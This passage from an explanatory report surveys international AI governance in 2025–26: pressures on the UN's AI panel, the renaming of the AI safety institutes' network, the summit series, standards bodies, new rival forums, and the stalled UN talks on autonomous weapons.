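Governments will have another chance to influence the panel when new members are appointed in 2029. The resolution does not specify whether members can serve again, and a member who hopes to do so has a reason to avoid offending the governments that vote on the list. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so a successor will draw up that list and could give governments' nominations much more weight than they had the first time, without any change to the resolution's text.

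Money is probably the easiest way to put pressure on the panel. Secretariat support has to come from the UN's existing resources. When a journalist asked Guterres at a press conference how a system about to run out of money would provide it, he said he had no doubt that funding would be found, according to the UN transcript. In June Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings, which the panel considers vital. A large contributor can hurt the panel by paying its UN dues late, and nobody could prove that the panel was the reason. A voluntary donor can also stop giving after a report it dislikes.

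Governments can also try to influence the panel's agenda. In June the European Union proposed a list of subjects for thematic briefs. India asked for "strict adherence to the agreed mandate" and warned against making risks the panel's sole focus. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, stressed the "crucial role of member states" in any future arrangements on AI. These are ordinary requests, and India's reading of the mandate is fair, because the resolution covers opportunities as well as risks. Appealing to the mandate would become steering if a government did it to exclude a subject it disliked. So far the panel has chosen its own subjects. Its first brief was about the OpenAI incident, which had not been on the list of possible subjects that Ressa gave the Assembly.

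In the earlier example of five states, an agreement was nearly useless if it left out a reluctant state that held most of an activity. The United States has a very large share of advanced AI development, but leaving it out matters less for a report than for a set of limits. The panel could examine what happened at OpenAI although Washington had voted against its members, and any government can use the result. But the panel cannot make American officials respond. They do not accept that they commissioned the report, and they can call it the work of a body they opposed.

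The governments that voted in favour have made only a slightly larger commitment. They appointed the authors but approved none of the findings, so a French or Indian minister can ignore the report almost as easily as an American one. Governments find an IPCC summary harder to disown because they approved it, and their officials learn about the subject by reviewing drafts for years. The UN panel publishes much faster and can be blunter, but officials are unlikely to learn as much from two discussions a year in the Assembly. Its first full annual report is due in May 2027, four months before the session that will review its terms.

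## AI safety institutes, summits, standards and weapons talks: how their remits have moved

The UN panel assesses published research and cannot test AI models itself, but Britain, the United States and other countries have set up offices that test advanced models, sometimes before companies release them. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union linked these offices in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has no founding treaty, so its members can change its remit whenever they agree to. They did so in December 2025 and removed the word "safety" from its name.

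### The institutes' network under its first name

The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in San Francisco with the United States as chair. In their *Mission statement* (2024), they affirmed a statement of intent from the Seoul AI summit six months earlier and described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

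They chose four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing models, common ways of interpreting the results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development. According to a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency, governments and foundations had pledged more than $11 million by the launch for work including research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual images of children. The members had also agreed that risk assessments should be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible, among other qualities.

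The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined the model's academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to invent details that were not in a supplied text. The main lesson was that small differences in how the institutes ran a test could change the result.

None of this was binding, and the network could not stop a company from releasing a model or require a member to test one. Its mandate was not substantive, which limited how much a reluctant state could gain by weakening it.

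President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The United States, the first chair of the international network of AI safety institutes, is not listed as a participant.

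### A new remit in Washington

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would keep testing models under voluntary agreements with companies, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess the AI systems of American adversaries.

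Two of CAISI's tasks concern other governments. It was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Reluctant governments seldom put their motives in writing so plainly, although the statement does not mention the network.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes the view that the institute's "core mission" continued under a new name.

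On testing, the later record supports the second view. A task force that the old institute founded to test AI for national security risks had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. That month CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as the old institute had done with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that a presidential order in June gave other agencies the lead on early access to new models, with NIST, CAISI's parent, to be consulted.

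### The renaming

The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflected the group's "evolving priorities" and would help the science of testing keep pace with the technology. The news service MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

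| | November 2024 | Since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | United States, as chair | United Kingdom, as coordinator |
| Stated purpose | A common technical understanding of AI safety risks and how to reduce them | Internationally recognised ways to measure and evaluate advanced AI |
| Main subjects | AI-generated content, model testing, risk assessment | Automated tests of models, with AI agents next |
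| Published guidance | A statement on the qualities of a good risk assessment | Eight points of agreement and five open questions, then a full guide to automated tests |

NAAIMES published its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July, when the members met in Seoul. It is for independent testers who run existing tests that a computer can mark. The guide advises them to decide what they want to measure, check that the test measures it, and watch for models that saw the questions in training. It also advises them to try to get a model's best performance, since a badly worded prompt can hide an ability.

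### Dilution or measurement science?

The case that a reluctant member diluted the network starts with timing, since the United States changed its own institute's name and purpose six months before the network changed its own. The renamed institute, CAISI, hosted the San Diego meeting and joined the discussions to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Those words come from the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted at more length by ANSI (2025), which coordinates American standards work. CAISI added that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts, including a draft guide to automated tests. The network's guide builds on that draft. Chinese companies have gained influence over ITU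 standards in the same way, by supplying the first text.

The scope of the guide also fits this reading. It leaves out red-teaming (trying to get past a model's safeguards), tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do harmful things they could not otherwise do. It also says little about agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. These areas bear most directly on misuse and loss of control. The members of 2024 had agreed on what a risk assessment should look like, but their successors could not agree on whether testers should work from a theory of how an ability could lead to harm. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as an open question.

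The network's turn to measurement may have been deliberate, since it was already heading that way. Testing methods were among its four original priorities, and the institutes mostly learned about method from their first joint test. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute after the Paris summit of February 2025, as Just Security notes, months before Washington dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. Reliable measurement is useful to any government, including one that wants strict rules. The guide also cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the United States would probably not have added if it controlled the text.

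The omissions also have an innocent explanation. New testers will probably begin with automated tests because they are cheap, and the guide says the network may cover the other kinds later. The members' other work still touches on dangerous abilities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian paper about which test materials to withhold, such as data on chemical and biological weapons, and says that agents will come next.

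CAISI itself claims American influence on the content, so the evidence for that is fairly strong. The evidence that Washington caused the renaming is only circumstantial. Neither the British announcement nor CAISI's account mentions an American request, and the other members may have changed the name unprompted to keep the United States interested. The United States stayed in the network while leaving 66 other bodies. The next guides should make it easier to tell which reading is right. Shared methods for red-teaming and for detecting misbehaviour would support the measurement reading, while a continued reliance on exam-style tests would support the dilution reading if CAISI does its more sensitive testing alone.

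### The summits

The network grew out of a series of AI summits that has changed in a similar way. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries signed its declaration, including the United States and China. The Seoul summit of May 2024 still focused on safety and produced the plan for the institutes' network. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

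American behaviour changed sharply between the second and third meetings. In Paris, Vice-President Vance attacked the European Union's AI Act and opposed restrictions on American companies, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. The United States did sign the very general New Delhi declaration, but made no specific commitments. DENIC reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, dismissed the UN's AI dialogue as a bureaucratic monster in his speech there.

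But the drift away from safety began before the change of government in Washington. NIST was already calling the French meeting the AI Action Summit in a November 2024 fact sheet, when President Biden was still in office. France wanted investment, and India wanted to speak for countries that mainly hope to gain access to the technology. Governments in general seem to share these priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's dialogue in July 2026, governments were the only group to put help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

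Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the summits have had limited effect because each host sets the agenda and the secretariat is improvised. They recommend a permanent secretariat, a coordinated agenda and separate technical meetings on the most advanced AI. Their group includes Yoshua Bengio, whose safety report began at Bletchley, so some of them have a stake in the series. Their diagnosis is still plausible, because the mandate expires after each summit and a reluctant state can wait for a host with other interests instead of trying to edit it. Switzerland will host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028.

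The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, shows the same lack of continuity. In 2023 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code of conduct under which AI developers report on how they manage risks. Ministers updated the reporting system in May 2026. A month later, G7 leaders held a summit in Évian, France, which AI executives attended. The leaders made commitments on protecting children, but their texts did not mention the process.

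### Standards for AI

The ITU has also taken up the subject covered by the institutes' network. In March 2025 it adopted a recommendation on benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build other products. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, launched an initiative in Geneva to build a shared system for such testing and asked organisations worldwide to pool their tests.

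*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two new ITU groups from the same week. Chinese participants lead the group on embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world), and its next meeting will be in Hangzhou. The other is about verifying the identity of AI agents. Its backers include Huawei and China Mobile, but also the French company Thales and the French and South Korean governments.

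Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom chairs the ITU's study group on security, so Chinese participants do not run everything there. He complained in Geneva that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while the Chinese "have planned it, they have organized themselves". This fits the ITU's earlier record, in which China's lead was greatest where it had little competition.

Western countries are stronger in ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint AI committee, SC 42, has had an American secretariat since it began work in 2017, and in 2023 it published a standard on how organisations should manage their use of AI. The IEC's secretary-general, Philippe Metzger, told Stokel-Walker that consensus has become much harder to reach. The European Union gave its own standards bodies the job of writing the detailed rules for its AI Act, and they approved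 the first in 2026.

Outsiders can follow what these committees adopt more easily than what they drop. European objections drew attention to the ITU's facial recognition draft. A dispute over which abilities a benchmark should cover would draw much less attention, though it may matter more, because a government that uses the benchmark to choose AI systems will not learn about the risks it omits.

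China and the United States have both written standards into their plans. China's July 2025 plan calls for using international standards organisations to build consensus, according to ANSI (2025), while CAISI has been instructed to pursue American dominance in standards. China belongs to the ITU but not to the network of AI safety institutes, so each country can promote its own way of testing AI where the other has less influence.

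### Shanghai, the G20 and Paris

New AI forums multiplied in 2026. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and on 16 July 2026 twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it there. President Xi Jinping said it would help align countries' rules and technical standards. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) connects it to a wider Chinese offer of free, downloadable models and training to developing countries. A State Department spokesperson replied that such offers end in dependence on Chinese infrastructure.

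The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. At its June 2026 summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth.

The two powers did agree on a text at the G20, a group of large economies, whose innovation ministers issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies on 2 September. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion piece, presents the statement as an American answer to Shanghai. According to the Atlantic Council, the American AI Action Plan had listed the G20, the G7, the OECD and ICANN among the bodies where Washington should counter its adversaries' influence.

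On 9 November France gathered signatures for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

| Forum in 2026 | Who is in | Who is out | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led statement on AI growth, June | United States and 34 others | China | Growth and partnership |
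| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | 29 states, including China | United States and all Western countries | Development, shared rules and standards |
| G20 ministers' statement, September | United States, China, European Union, India and others | Countries outside the G20 | Innovation, skills, intellectual property, standards, supply chains |
| Paris Call, November | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | United States, China, Google and Meta | Outside testing and incident alerts |

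Only one of the four includes both the United States and China, and it covers no safety subject, at least in the Washington Examiner's list. Neither country belongs to the only one devoted to safety. The UN panel's preliminary report, as Tanner and colleagues note, puts the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at about 15 per cent. A group without either country can cover at most a tenth of that computing power. In the earlier example, an agreement's effect is its depth times its coverage, so to achieve the same effect such a group would need rules ten times as deep as those the two powers would accept.

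This calculation understates the reach of the Paris Call. Three of the leading American developers signed it, so it covers more of the world's advanced AI than a count of states suggests. Companies can make promises that their government will not. But they can also withdraw more easily than a state can leave a treaty, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when outside testing applies.

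The Shanghai organisation has more governments but so far less content. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which unnamed participants called it more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and said it had few African members despite its appeal to developing countries. China still describes the UN as the main channel for governing AI, but it can use both bodies and move an issue to Shanghai if it dislikes the UN's approach.

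### Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of consensus

Governments have tried longest to agree on AI in weapons. In 2013 the members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided to start discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties take every decision by consensus and last adopted a protocol in 2003.

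About 100 states want legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Washington and Moscow, which both make such weapons, prefer voluntary guidelines and open-ended discussions.

In September 2026 a UN expert group met in Geneva to finish a text on AI weapons that a treaty could build on. The Washington Post described the last day using documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, and Tan (2026) summarises its report for the Chinese state news agency in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. According to this account, the UN turned off its cameras and civil society observers left the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and revised the text faster than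 small delegations could follow. They removed requirements that weapons behave in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that a person review the targets an AI system picks before an attack. Yu (2026) reports in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that the changes were made in the final fifteen hours.

Some of the passages lost to the American deletions resembled the Pentagon's own rules. A 2023 directive calls for human judgement in the use of such weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it within 90 days, and by late September the Pentagon had not published the new version. Keeping the passages in the UN text would have made it harder for the United States to relax its own directive. The deletions are therefore steering in the strict sense, although outsiders cannot tell whether the revision was the reason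 for them.

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on an "instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. More states voted in favour than want a treaty, partly because an instrument need not be binding. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a more definite plan from Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, for thirty days of negotiation over two years.

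The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide. Russia held up the first day by disputing observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Members then argued over the wording of the mandate, and Løvold traces its successive versions in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Date | Proposed task |
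|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate" |
| Friday, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

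The final version gives governments two years to produce a text, but they have not settled whether it will bind anyone. Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, says this is what Russia and the United States had sought. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed part of this account, saying that some countries objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" (quoted in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Russia's part in the last night is better documented than America's. Its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The American role is clearer in the September edits.

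The verb in a mandate may by itself matter less than campaigners fear. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's request, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, and it could vote if consensus failed. The CCW's members have not agreed that they are writing a treaty, and they cannot vote. Thöni hopes they will work out which weapons existing law forbids and which it allows with limits, a distinction that would be useful even in a non-binding text.

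Some campaigners now want states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. Groups of willing states did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after CCW talks disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and five European countries that border Russia have recently left the landmine treaty. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could go further and be agreed sooner than anything the CCW will produce, but it would probably not cover the United States, Russia or Israel. Armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.
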